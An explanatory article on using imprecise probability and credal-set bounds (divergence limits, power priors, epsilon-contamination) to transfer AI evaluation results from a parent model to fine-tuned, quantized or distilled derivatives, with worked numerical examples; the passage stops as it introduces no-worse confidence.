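# Imprecise probability and credal-set bounds for transferring AI evaluation results from a parent model to its derivatives

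## The question and the basic concepts

Imprecise probability is a family of statistical methods that estimate probabilities as ranges instead of single numbers. The range comes from running the same calculation on every probability distribution consistent with the evidence. These methods are suited to cases where an AI model is changed after testing, and someone has to use the old model's test results to estimate how often the new one will fail in use.

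The *parent model* is the model that was evaluated, and a *derivative* is a model made from it. Fine-tuning makes a derivative by training the parent further, usually on a narrower set of data. Distillation trains a second, often smaller, model to imitate the parent's outputs. Quantization stores the parent's weights at lower precision, and merging combines the weights of several models into one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models with public weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An organization that obtains a derivative has to decide whether to deploy, block or patch it, often without full details of how it was made.

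Documentation is of limited help. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the same site. Nearly all had a descriptive "model card" and about three quarters had fields about safety, but the safety sections often contained general disclaimers with no test protocol or observed failures. They propose a replacement card with a warning that safety properties do not transfer automatically to derivatives and a request for new evaluation after fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

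New evaluation is expensive, though. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars for a frontier model. For the longer-running SWE-bench Multimodal, it gives a cost of more than $2,200 per pass for the most expensive of three models. A development cycle can involve dozens of passes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that overall benchmarking costs were still rising in late 2025 even though the price of running a model of given quality was falling, probably because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

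Developers use earlier evaluation results to judge related models. Anthropic did so openly in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and inferred that Claude Fable 5 would behave similarly because the two share one underlying model. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judged that model's risk partly by reference to the assessment of Fable 5. Few people would dispute the inference from Mythos to Fable, but such inferences become harder to defend as the change between models gets larger.

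### What a clean test record shows

The *failure rate* is the probability that a model fails on one task drawn at random from its use. Reliability engineers call it probability of failure on demand, and use it for equipment such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the tasks a system is given in use. A model whose tasks are nine tenths summarizing and one tenth writing code has a different profile from one with those proportions reversed, and generally a different failure rate.

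*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes two further assumptions explicit. The first is that each task ends in either success or failure, with failure defined in advance. The second is that tasks are independent of one another, which is reasonable if every task starts in a fresh session. If an agent carries memory from one task to the next, the tasks are not independent and the simple formulas below do not apply.

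One invented example runs through everything that follows, and every calculation on it is an illustration. A parent model has passed 3,000 tests, drawn at random from its operational profile, without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, it passes one test with probability $1-p$ and 3,000 independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

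$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.000998$$

That is about 0.1%, or one failure per thousand tasks. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, $n$ clean tests give a bound of roughly $3/n$. A bound of 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean tests.

A clean record is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion and then sees a program run for some period without failing should give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. In the running example, if every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, the chance of another 3,000 clean tasks is 3001/6001, almost exactly a half.

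The bound of 0.1% also applies to only one operational profile. Suppose the parent never fails at summarizing but fails on 0.5% of coding tasks, and coding made up a tenth of its tests. Its overall failure rate is then 0.05%, and a model with that rate has about a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a customer uses the same model, unaltered, for work that is 60% coding, the failure rate becomes 0.3%, three times the supposed upper bound. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of operating systems differed greatly from site to site, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) cautions that error rates in its tests are not representative of average production traffic, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does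 not establish reliability across settings.

The bound applies only to the parent model. Let $q$ be the derivative's failure rate. The equation above contains $p$ but not $q$, so every $q$ from 0 to 1 fits the parent's clean record equally well unless we assume some relation between $q$ and $p$. Knowing that the change was small is not enough to justify such an assumption, because small changes to software can have large effects. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the extra unreliability from a bad fix has no upper limit, and they saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time. They also found that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

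A track record offers some help. Suppose a fine-tuning recipe has produced ten derivatives, and testing found all ten acceptable. If each derivative is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and the observer starts with no opinion about that chance, the expected chance of success after $n$ successes in $n$ trials is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For the eleventh derivative that gives 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves one chance in twelve that it is not acceptable. The estimate also assumes that the eleventh use of the recipe resembles the other ten.

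### From one prior to a set of priors

Bayesian statistics normally expresses such assumptions as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity before the data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the data under that value, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the data arrive.

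Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the step from one prior to many with a coin that has landed heads 3 times in 10 tosses. Their priors belong to the Beta family, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After 3 heads and 7 tails, Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) becomes Beta($\alpha+3$, $\beta+7$), so we can think of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as imaginary heads and tails counted before the first real toss. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives a Beta(5, 9) posterior, which has a mean of 5/14, or about 0.36.

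Why Beta(2, 2), though? Someone else might prefer Beta(1, 3) or Beta(3, 1), and ten tosses are too few to settle the argument. So let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each take any value from 1 to 3. The lowest posterior mean comes from $\alpha=1$, $\beta=3$ and equals 4/14, or 0.29. The highest comes from $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$ and equals 6/14, or 0.43. (The range printed in the paper, 0.31 to 0.38, is too narrow for the priors it lists.)

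A *credal set* is the set of all probability distributions compatible with what one knows. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. In the coin example, the posterior mean is also the probability of heads on the next toss, so heads has a lower probability of 0.29 and an upper probability of 0.43. The probability of tails ranges from 0.57 to 0.71, because the upper probability of an event is always one minus the lower probability of its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee. Each member holds one definite prior and applies Bayes' rule to the same data, and the range is the disagreement that remains among them. *Robust Bayesian analysis* means repeating a Bayesian calculation over a set of priors and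 reporting the range of answers.

With these priors, the width of the range after $n$ tosses is $2/(n+4)$. It falls from 0.5 before any toss to 0.14 after ten and 0.02 after a hundred.

The main argument for credal sets compares two coins, one known to be fair and one that nobody has ever seen tossed. A single probability of heads would plausibly be 0.5 for both, although the first 0.5 rests on knowledge and the second on the lack of it. A credal set can distinguish them by giving exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. Defenders of single priors reply that a single prior already captures the difference, since a few tosses would change the second probability a lot and the first hardly at all. That is true, but someone who receives only the figure 0.5 cannot tell which coin it describes. The width of the range is also an imperfect measure of how much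 evidence there is, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range even when there is plenty of testimony.

*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) distinguishes two ways to interpret the set. In the first, every prior in the set must be a sensible opinion, and the range shows how much the conclusion depends on which one is chosen. In the second, only the behaviour of the set as a whole matters, and individual priors may be quite odd. The distinction matters in practice for a derivative model, because a critic who finds one absurd prior in the set has a good objection under the first interpretation but a weak one under the second.

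### Confidence intervals, credible intervals and ranges over priors

Readers often take any pair of numbers around an estimate to mean the same thing. The coin shows how different they can be.

A standard 95% *confidence interval* for the chance of heads, after 3 heads in 10 tosses, runs from 0.07 to 0.65. It uses no prior. The 95% describes the procedure. If many people each tossed the coin ten times and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true chance. Littlewood and Strigini found this interpretation contrived because it relies on experiments that nobody performed, and they preferred the Bayesian alternative.

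That alternative is a *credible interval*. Under the Beta(2, 2) prior, the posterior puts 95% of its probability between 0.14 and 0.61. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true chance lies in this interval with probability 95%.

The *range over priors*, 0.29 to 0.43, shows how far the posterior mean moves as the prior changes. It has no percentage attached, so it doesn't tell us that the true chance probably lies inside it. Every prior in the set still leaves a good deal of uncertainty around its own mean, so the range can be much narrower than the other two intervals without reflecting more information. To combine the two kinds of uncertainty, one can compute a 95% credible interval for every prior and take the lowest and highest endpoints, which for the coin gives 0.09 to 0.68.

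In the running example, the confidence bound for the parent is 0.10%. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives a 95% credible bound of 0.16%, and priors with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 1 and 3 give bounds from 0.10% to 0.21%. Nobody would seriously hold these priors about a well-built model, since they put its expected failure rate between 25% and 75% before testing. But they show that the choice of prior can double the bound even after 3,000 tests, whereas it had little effect after a hundred coin tosses. This is because $\alpha$ now counts imaginary failures, and the tests produced no real failures to outweigh them.

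### Origins, and the vacuous bound

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the theory of credal sets from the 1970s, most fully in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He held that a person who sees the evidence perfectly clearly may still be right to refuse a definite probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the term "imprecise probability" owes its popularity largely to Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, which built a full statistical theory on the idea. Statisticians with more practical aims had meanwhile developed similar calculations. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines its subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

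Both traditions have to deal with sets that are too large. Strictly, a range is *vacuous* if it runs from 0 to 1. In practice, a bound is vacuous if it rules out nothing relevant to the decision. For example, a guarantee that a derivative fails on at most 5% of tasks is vacuous to a buyer who needs to know whether it fails on more than 0.1%.

It is tempting to be as cautious as possible and admit every prior whatsoever. The result is a range that no evidence can narrow. Take the hypothesis that the derivative's failure rate is below 0.1%, and let $x$ be its prior probability. If some test result has probability $a$ when the hypothesis is true and $b$ when it is false, the posterior probability is

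$$\frac{a\,x}{a\,x+b\,(1-x)}$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, this expression also takes every value from 0 to 1. Even a result 100 times more likely under the hypothesis raises a committee member who began at one in ten thousand to only about 1%, and some members always began lower. Walley accepted this as the natural consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and observed that priors close to vacuous can still lead to reasonable conclusions. A usable bound for a derivative therefore has to start from a smaller set of distributions, and whoever reports the bound has to justify leaving out the others.

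## Bounds from assumptions about how much the model changed

A parent's clean record limits the derivative's failure rate only if we assume something about how the two models are related. Statisticians have worked out the consequences of several such assumptions, three of which concern the size of the change. The first limits how much the model's outputs have changed. The second counts each test of the parent as some fraction of a test of the derivative. The third bases most of the prior on the parent's record and lets the rest be any distribution. Each assumption defines a credal set, and the bound is the worst value that any member of the set gives.

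### A limit on how far the outputs moved

For any prompt, a language model gives a probability to every possible response. Write $P$ for the parent's distribution over responses and $Q$ for the derivative's. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set $A$ of responses:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

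The responses that count as failures form one such set. So if the distance is at most $d$, the derivative's failure rate $q$ is at most $p+d$, where $p$ is the parent's rate. For example, if $p$ is 0.1% and $d$ is 1%, then $q$ is at most 1.1%. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove the same bound for any score between 0 and 1, and show that it still holds after averaging over prompts if both models face the same distribution of prompts. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) lists the set of all distributions within a fixed total variation distance of a given distribution as one of the standard credal sets in robust statistics.

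This bound allows the entire change to consist of new failures, however rare failures were before. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) rejects total variation as a safety limit on training for a related reason. If training rewards some behaviour and only total variation limits the change, training shifts probability to the actions that maximize the reward, which may be the ones to avoid.

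Reports on changed models more often give the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. The divergence of the derivative from the parent is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

In words, take a response that the derivative writes, find how many times likelier the derivative was to write it than the parent, take the logarithm, and average over responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. *Pinsker's inequality* converts this into total variation:

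$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) shows that fine-tuning can change a model's rate of harmful responses by at most the square root of half the average divergence.

In the running example, suppose the divergence is at most 0.02 nats per response, and take the parent's failure rate to be 0.1%, the upper bound from its 3,000 clean tests. By Pinsker's inequality, the failure rate changes by at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so the derivative fails on at most 10.1% of tasks. This bound is about a hundred times the parent's, which makes it too loose to be useful to most buyers.

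A better bound comes from the same information. Sort all responses into two groups, failures and successes. The full divergence equals the divergence between these two-outcome distributions plus further terms for differences within each group, and the further terms are never negative. Therefore

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

With $p=0.001$ and 0.02 on the right-hand side, the largest $q$ that satisfies the inequality is 0.0124. No formula gives $q$ directly, but a computer can find it numerically at once. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends the numerical solution because it is always at least as tight as Pinsker's inequality and its refinements.

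The gap between 10.1% and 1.2% comes from one step in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, which Lee and colleagues write out. With $p$ fixed, the left side above is a function of $q$ that has zero value and zero slope at $q=p$, and its curvature at any point $u$ is $1/(u(1-u))$. Pinsker's inequality replaces the curvature everywhere with its minimum, which is 4, at $u=0.5$. At $u=0.001$ the true curvature is about 1,000, so a given divergence can move a rare failure rate much less than it can move a rate near one half, a difference that Pinsker's inequality ignores.

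The order of the two models also matters. If the 0.02 nats is the divergence of the parent from the derivative, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, the exact bound is about 2.4% instead of 1.2%. The difference is clearest for a parent that never fails. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* notes that an outcome that is impossible for the original model stays impossible if the changed model's divergence from it is finite. The same 0.02-nat limit on $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ would let the failure rate rise from zero to $1-e^{-0.02}$, or just under 2%.

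Response length affects the bound even more. The divergence for a whole response is the average divergence per token multiplied by the number of tokens, a fact used by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) measured average per-token divergences of roughly 0.0001 to 0.0003 nats for Qwen3 models after quantization to the 8-bit format MXINT8. The table shows the bound for responses of different lengths, using the bottom of that range and a parent failure rate of 0.1%.

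| Tokens per response | Nats per response | Pinsker bound | Exact bound, derivative from parent | Exact bound, parent from derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002 | 3.3% | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 10.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 31.7% | 6.3% | 18.7% |
| 20,000 | 2 | none | 39% | 87% |

So the assumption of 0.02 nats is realistic for a careful 8-bit copy that gives short answers, but not for much else. *INT v.s. FP* found 0.002 to 0.009 nats per token for NVFP4, a 4-bit format. For simple rounding to 4 bits, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a median of 0.108 nats per token, with some models as high as 0.75. At the median, a 200-token response has a divergence of over 20 nats, and the bound is then practically 100% in whichever direction one measures the divergence.

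Fine-tuning can move a model much further. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on three tasks and found divergences of the parent from the derivative between 0.4 and 1,254.7. Their table gives no unit, but if these are nats per response, even the smallest allows a failure rate of 0.1% to rise to about a third. The model with that divergence lost an average of only half a percentage point of accuracy on tasks outside its training. The bound is valid but far above what happened, because it has to cover every change to the model that would produce the same divergence.

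The exact inequality guarantees that the failure rate at most doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, only if the derivative's divergence from the parent is below 0.0004 nats per response. For 200-token responses, that is 0.000002 nats per token, about a fiftieth of the smallest per-token figure for the 8-bit models.

Two other measures, total variation distance and the *density ratio*, avoid some of these problems. Felicio compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most likely next token changed. The rate of change was close to the total variation distance in almost every setting, with a median ratio of 1.05, whereas its relation to KL divergence varied fourfold between models and texts. When two compression methods had clearly different rates of change but came from reports on different models and texts, KL divergence ranked them in the wrong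 order in 11% of cases and total variation in 1%. Total variation is therefore the better number to publish, although Felicio does not study how changed tokens lead to wrong answers. A bound on the density ratio limits how far the odds between any two events can move. If the odds of failure can at most triple, a failure probability of 0.1% can rise to just under 0.3%. A buyer would like such a limit, but it has to hold for every response, including those that nobody has seen.

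### Why sampled prompts can mislead

The bounds above assume the divergence is known. In practice, evaluators must estimate it from a sample of prompts, and the estimate depends a good deal on which prompts they choose.

Training software often records divergence automatically, but on the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues show that bounding the loss in performance requires the divergence on the old task's prompts, measured along responses that the old model writes. The two divergences agree only if the tasks are similar. In their experiments on models that process images and text, the usual penalty on new-task divergence failed to prevent forgetting. The settings in which a model runs also matter. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, note that a measured rate of unsafe answers depends on the prompts, the model's mode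 and its sampling method. When they switched on "thinking" mode in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its rate of unsafe final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. Both modes used the same weights, so comparing the weights in any one mode would have shown no divergence.

New-task divergence may still be useful as a rough predictor. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that it reliably predicted how much a model forgot. Chen and colleagues found a more moderate correlation of 0.52 between divergence and lost accuracy, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was positive on one dataset and often negative on another, though each correlation was calculated from only six models. Such a correlation can help decide which derivatives to test first, but it can't replace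 the bound.

Rare prompts are a problem even if the sample comes from the right operational profile. Suppose the derivative behaves exactly like the parent except on one prompt in 200, where it always fails. Its failure rate is then about 0.6%. Chen and colleagues estimated divergence from 100 examples, and a sample of that size has a 61% chance of containing none of the bad prompts. If it contains none, the estimated divergence is zero and the bound is 0.1%, a sixth of the true rate. The error comes from the estimate rather than the inequality, since the true average divergence is at least 0.035 nats, which gives a bound well above 0.6%.

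Finding such prompts by measuring divergence takes as many samples as ordinary testing, about 600 for a 95% chance of including at least one. On the prompts sampled, measuring divergence has the advantage of comparing whole distributions instead of recording a single pass or failure, and it does not require anyone to judge the answers. But KL divergence has no upper limit on any single prompt, so small values on the sampled prompts, however many there are, cannot by themselves bound the average. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a sample can give an upper confidence bound on its average. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces random error through Rao-Blackwellization, a classical technique that replaces some of the sampling with exact averages, but it cannot provide information about unsampled prompts.

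An average can also hide large changes on prompts that were in the sample. Entesari and Fazlyab (*Beyond Average Safety*, 2026) prove that fine-tuning can do little damage on average while doing severe damage on a fixed fraction of safety prompts. For example, a derivative that is unchanged on 99% of prompts and has a divergence of 2 nats on the other 1% has an average divergence of 0.02 nats. For a customer who uses only prompts from that 1%, the bound on the failure rate is 39%, as in the last row of the table, assuming that the parent failed on 0.1% of those prompts too. Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting the fraction of prompts on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount, and in their main experiments they aim to keep that fraction to 5%.

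### Counting parent tests at a discount

Medical statisticians have a similar problem with old trials. An earlier trial of the same drug says something about today's patients, though less than a trial of the same size on today's patients would. In 2000 Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the *power prior* for such cases. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) gives the definition. Take the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data for each value of the unknown quantity, raise it to a power $a$ between 0 and 1, and multiply by a starting prior $\pi_0$:

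$$\pi(q)\;\propto\;L(q;\text{old data})^{\,a}\;\pi_0(q)$$

The power $a$ is the *discount factor*. At 0 it discards the old data, and at 1 it gives them the same weight as new data.

The likelihood of 3,000 clean tests is $(1-q)^{3000}$, and raising it to the power $a$ gives $(1-q)^{3000a}$, the likelihood of $3000a$ clean tests. So a factor of 0.1 means that 3,000 clean tests of the parent count as 300 clean tests of the derivative. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) notes that this equivalence to a smaller number of tests holds approximately for power priors in general and gives the factor its practical meaning.

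Now suppose the derivative has passed 100 tests of its own without a failure, and start from a uniform prior, in which every failure rate is equally likely. The posterior is proportional to $(1-q)^{3000a+100}$. This is a Beta(1, $3000a+101$) distribution, with mean

$$\frac{1}{3000a+102}$$

| Discount factor | Parent tests count as | Posterior mean failure rate | 95% credible upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
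| 1 | 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 0.25% | 0.74% |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.76% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.98% | 2.9% |

An assessor who cannot defend a single factor can use a range of factors, which gives a range of posterior means. If every factor from 0 to 1 is possible, the mean runs from 0.03% to 0.98%. The upper bound is the mean from the derivative's own 100 tests alone, so the parent's 3,000 tests reduce only the lower bound. Reducing the upper bound requires a minimum factor above zero, and the case for the derivative then depends almost entirely on that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, the upper bound falls from 0.98% to 0.25%.

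The *normalized power prior* lets the data inform the factor by treating it as another unknown with its own prior. In the running example, if all factors from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, the derivative's 100 clean tests raise the expected factor only from 0.50 to 0.53. The change is small because the chance of 100 clean tests, given a factor $a$, is $(3000a+1)/(3000a+101)$, which is above 75% for every factor over 0.1. Even an endless run of clean derivative tests would raise the expected factor no higher than two thirds.

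Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, proved that this is a general feature of the method. As data accumulate, the method can discount the old data completely but cannot pool them fully with the new data, even if the two agree perfectly. *ANPP* (2024) cites a result that the factor's posterior distribution shrinks to a point at zero if the old and new data differ at all. This makes the method somewhat cautious, because a derivative that differs from its parent eventually stops getting credit for the parent's results. But this happens only after the derivative has had many tests, when the parent's record hardly matters any more. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* derives an optimal factor that reaches 1 for fully compatible data, but using it requires knowing how compatible the data are.

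A single factor for the whole record is often too crude. *BayesPPDSurv* (2024), which describes statistical software for medical trials, allows a separate factor for each old dataset. For a derivative fine-tuned on legal documents, one could use a high factor for the parent's arithmetic tests and a low one for its legal tests. *ANPP* also mentions a formula by Chen and Ibrahim that links the factor to the spread between datasets in a *hierarchical model*, which treats each dataset's rate as a draw from a common distribution. Measurements of how far failure rates have drifted between earlier parents and their derivatives could then help set the factor.

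With any fixed discount factor above zero, enough clean parent tests can make the upper bound on the derivative's failure rate as low as we like. At a factor of 0.01, three million parent tests without a failure count as 30,000 tests, and give a 95% upper bound of 0.01% for a derivative that nobody has ever run. That bound is unjustified, because no amount of testing the parent shows what happened in the later fine-tuning. A discount factor is a reasonable way to express that parent tests are less relevant than derivative tests, but a poor way to express that the fine-tuning may have broken something.

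### Leaving part of the prior open

*Epsilon-contamination* expresses that second worry directly. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) defines it as a set of priors, each a mixture of one carefully chosen prior $\pi_0$ and some other distribution $g$:

$$\pi=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon\,g$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed number and $g$ is any member of a chosen class, which can be as wide as all distributions. According to *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), George Box and Peter Huber seem to have independently introduced the robust Bayesian idea of examining answers over such neighbourhoods. James Berger, with Mark Berliner and others, developed the contamination approach in the 1980s using various choices of $g$.

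In the running example, let $\pi_0$ be the posterior from the parent's 3,000 clean tests under a uniform prior, applied unchanged to the derivative. Its density is $3001(1-q)^{3000}$. Let $\varepsilon$ be 10% and $g$ be any distribution. In effect, the assessor is 90% confident that the parent's record describes the derivative and has no opinion about $q$ if it doesn't.

The upper probability that the derivative fails on more than 1% of tasks is 10%. Under $\pi_0$ alone the probability is $0.99^{3001}$, less than one in ten trillion, so we can ignore it. The 10% comes from the worst $g$, which puts all its weight above 1%.

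Then the derivative passes $n$ tests. The chance of this under $\pi_0$ is

$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,3001(1-q)^{3000}\,dq=\frac{3001}{3001+n}$$

The worst $g$ still lies entirely above 1%, but now its exact position matters. A failure rate of 20% would almost certainly have shown itself in 100 tests, so a $g$ located there would lose nearly all its weight. The most damaging choice is a rate only just above 1%, which has the best chance of passing, $0.99^n$. Bayes' rule gives the upper probability:

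$$\frac{0.1\times 0.99^{n}}{0.9\times\dfrac{3001}{3001+n}+0.1\times 0.99^{n}}$$

After 100 clean tests this is $0.0366/(0.8710+0.0366)$, or 4.0%. After 300 it is $0.0049/(0.8182+0.0049)$, or 0.6%. The lower probability stays practically at zero throughout, because $g$ might describe a model that never fails. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) gives the general rule that the posterior mean is again a weighted average of the posterior means under $\pi_0$ and $g$, with weights that depend on how well each explains the data.

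More testing of the parent would barely help. Even if the parent had passed infinitely many tests, the figure after 100 clean derivative tests would fall only from 4.0% to 3.9%. A discount factor gives the opposite result, which seems less accurate for fine-tuned models.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If a buyer's threshold is a 0.1% failure rate, the upper probability that the derivative exceeds it is 14.5% before testing, 13.5% after 100 clean tests and 11.7% after 300. It falls slowly because a few hundred tests are too few to distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand tasks from one that never fails.

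It also depends on which distributions are allowed for $g$. The worst case above assumes that if the fine-tuning went wrong, the failure rate must be just over 1%, which is a strange opinion to hold. If $g is uniform instead, the probability after 100 clean tests is 0.04%, a hundredth of the worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find similarly strange priors in their worst cases, with all the probability on a few isolated points. They treat the assessor's beliefs as constraints, and the strange prior is the least favourable one that satisfies them. They also stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular question. Here, the worst $g$ for the 0.1% threshold puts all its probability just above 0.1%.

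Walley's best-known model for pass-or-fail data instead lets the prior mean failure rate be anything between 0 and 1, but fixes how many imaginary tests the prior counts for, usually one or two. After 100 real tests with no failures, and with the prior counting for two, the expected failure rate lies between 0 and 2/102, or about 2%. An assessor who uses this model needs no opinion about the parent, but also gets no benefit from its record. Contamination starts from a definite opinion and loosens it, so the parent's tests do count, but only within the 90% of the prior based on that opinion.

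### What would support each assumption

If 100 tests of the derivative have found no failures, the upper probability that it fails on more than 1% of tasks depends on what is assumed about the change. It is 1.8% with a minimum discount factor of 0.1, 36% with a minimum of zero, and 4.0% with ten per cent contamination. A divergence of 0.02 nats instead limits the failure rate itself to 1.2% before any derivative test, which is slightly too high to rule out a rate above 1%. These figures are equally correct, but they follow from different claims about the change, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

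A limit on divergence is the easiest to check by measurement, because it concerns two models that already exist. The assessor needs the probabilities that both models give to the same responses, which usually requires access to the weights. The prompts have to come from the derivative's operational profile, with the system instructions and settings it has in use. The assessor also needs some reason to think that the sample has not missed a rare group of prompts. This is fairly easy to give for an 8-bit copy, which changes every weight slightly and involves no new training data, but not for a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour on some prompts more than on others.

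Justifying a minimum discount factor requires evidence from other pairs of models. The assessor would want many parent-derivative pairs with a similar kind of change and with failure rates measured on the same tasks. If the two rates in each pair were usually close, a substantial factor would be reasonable. One derivative's own tests can't supply this evidence, as the movement from 0.50 to 0.53 shows.

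Contamination requires an estimate of how often a change of this kind goes wrong, but not of how badly. A track record can provide that estimate. For the fine-tuning recipe with ten acceptable derivatives out of ten, the chance that the next would not be acceptable was about 8%, so 10% seems sensible. But this works only if "acceptable" means that the parent's record was a good guide to the derivative, which is a stricter test than most developers apply.

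All three assumptions are about how much the failure rate may have changed. An assessor may find it easier to say how likely the derivative is to be no worse than its parent, but that requires a different calculation.

### The objection that the width is subjective

A critic can reasonably object that the 10% contamination is arbitrary. After 100 clean tests, a contamination of 5% gives an upper probability of 2.0% and a contamination of 20% gives 8.6%, so the upper probability is nearly proportional to the contamination the assessor chose. The same objection applies to the minimum discount factor, and to a divergence limit based on judgement instead of measurement. If the set of priors was meant to avoid an arbitrary choice, it seems to have replaced that choice with another.

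The choice of class also matters, because two sets of priors may both look like accurate descriptions of limited knowledge but differ in how stable their answers are. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* shows that a set of priors with a few adjustable parameters can give stable answers, while a set that fixes only a few features of the prior and leaves the rest free can give answers too unstable to be useful.

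Robust Bayesians reply that anyone who uses a single prior makes the same choice less visibly, by setting $\varepsilon=0$. That amounts to complete certainty that the parent's record describes the derivative, which few people would defend. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adopt sets of priors for language models because any single prior is so often controversial. Salako and Muhammad explain that robust methods treat the gap between the bounds as a measure of how sensitive a conclusion is to the prior. If the gap is small enough, people who disagree about the prior can still agree about the conclusion. On this view, 10% is a deliberate disturbance used to test whether the conclusion holds, and it need not be defended as an exact belief.

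This reply is convincing if the assessor reports several widths, but much less so if the reader sees only "at most 4%". The choice of width also matters less after testing. After 300 clean tests, contaminations of 5% and 20% give upper probabilities of 0.3% and 1.3%. Their ratio is about the same as before, but both are now low enough for many purposes. An assessor can also report the smallest contamination that would change the decision, so the reader only has to judge whether that much doubt is reasonable.

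## Worst-case failure rates when a new system is believed no worse than the old

Regulators often ask whether a new system is at least as good as the one it replaces. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, the maker of a new medical device can get simplified approval by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that people made such claims in many industries but that nobody seemed to have formalized them. They defined the *no-worse confidence*, $c$, as the probability that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. A developer who is 90% sure that fine-tuning has not made a model fail more often has a no-worse confidence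 of 0.9.

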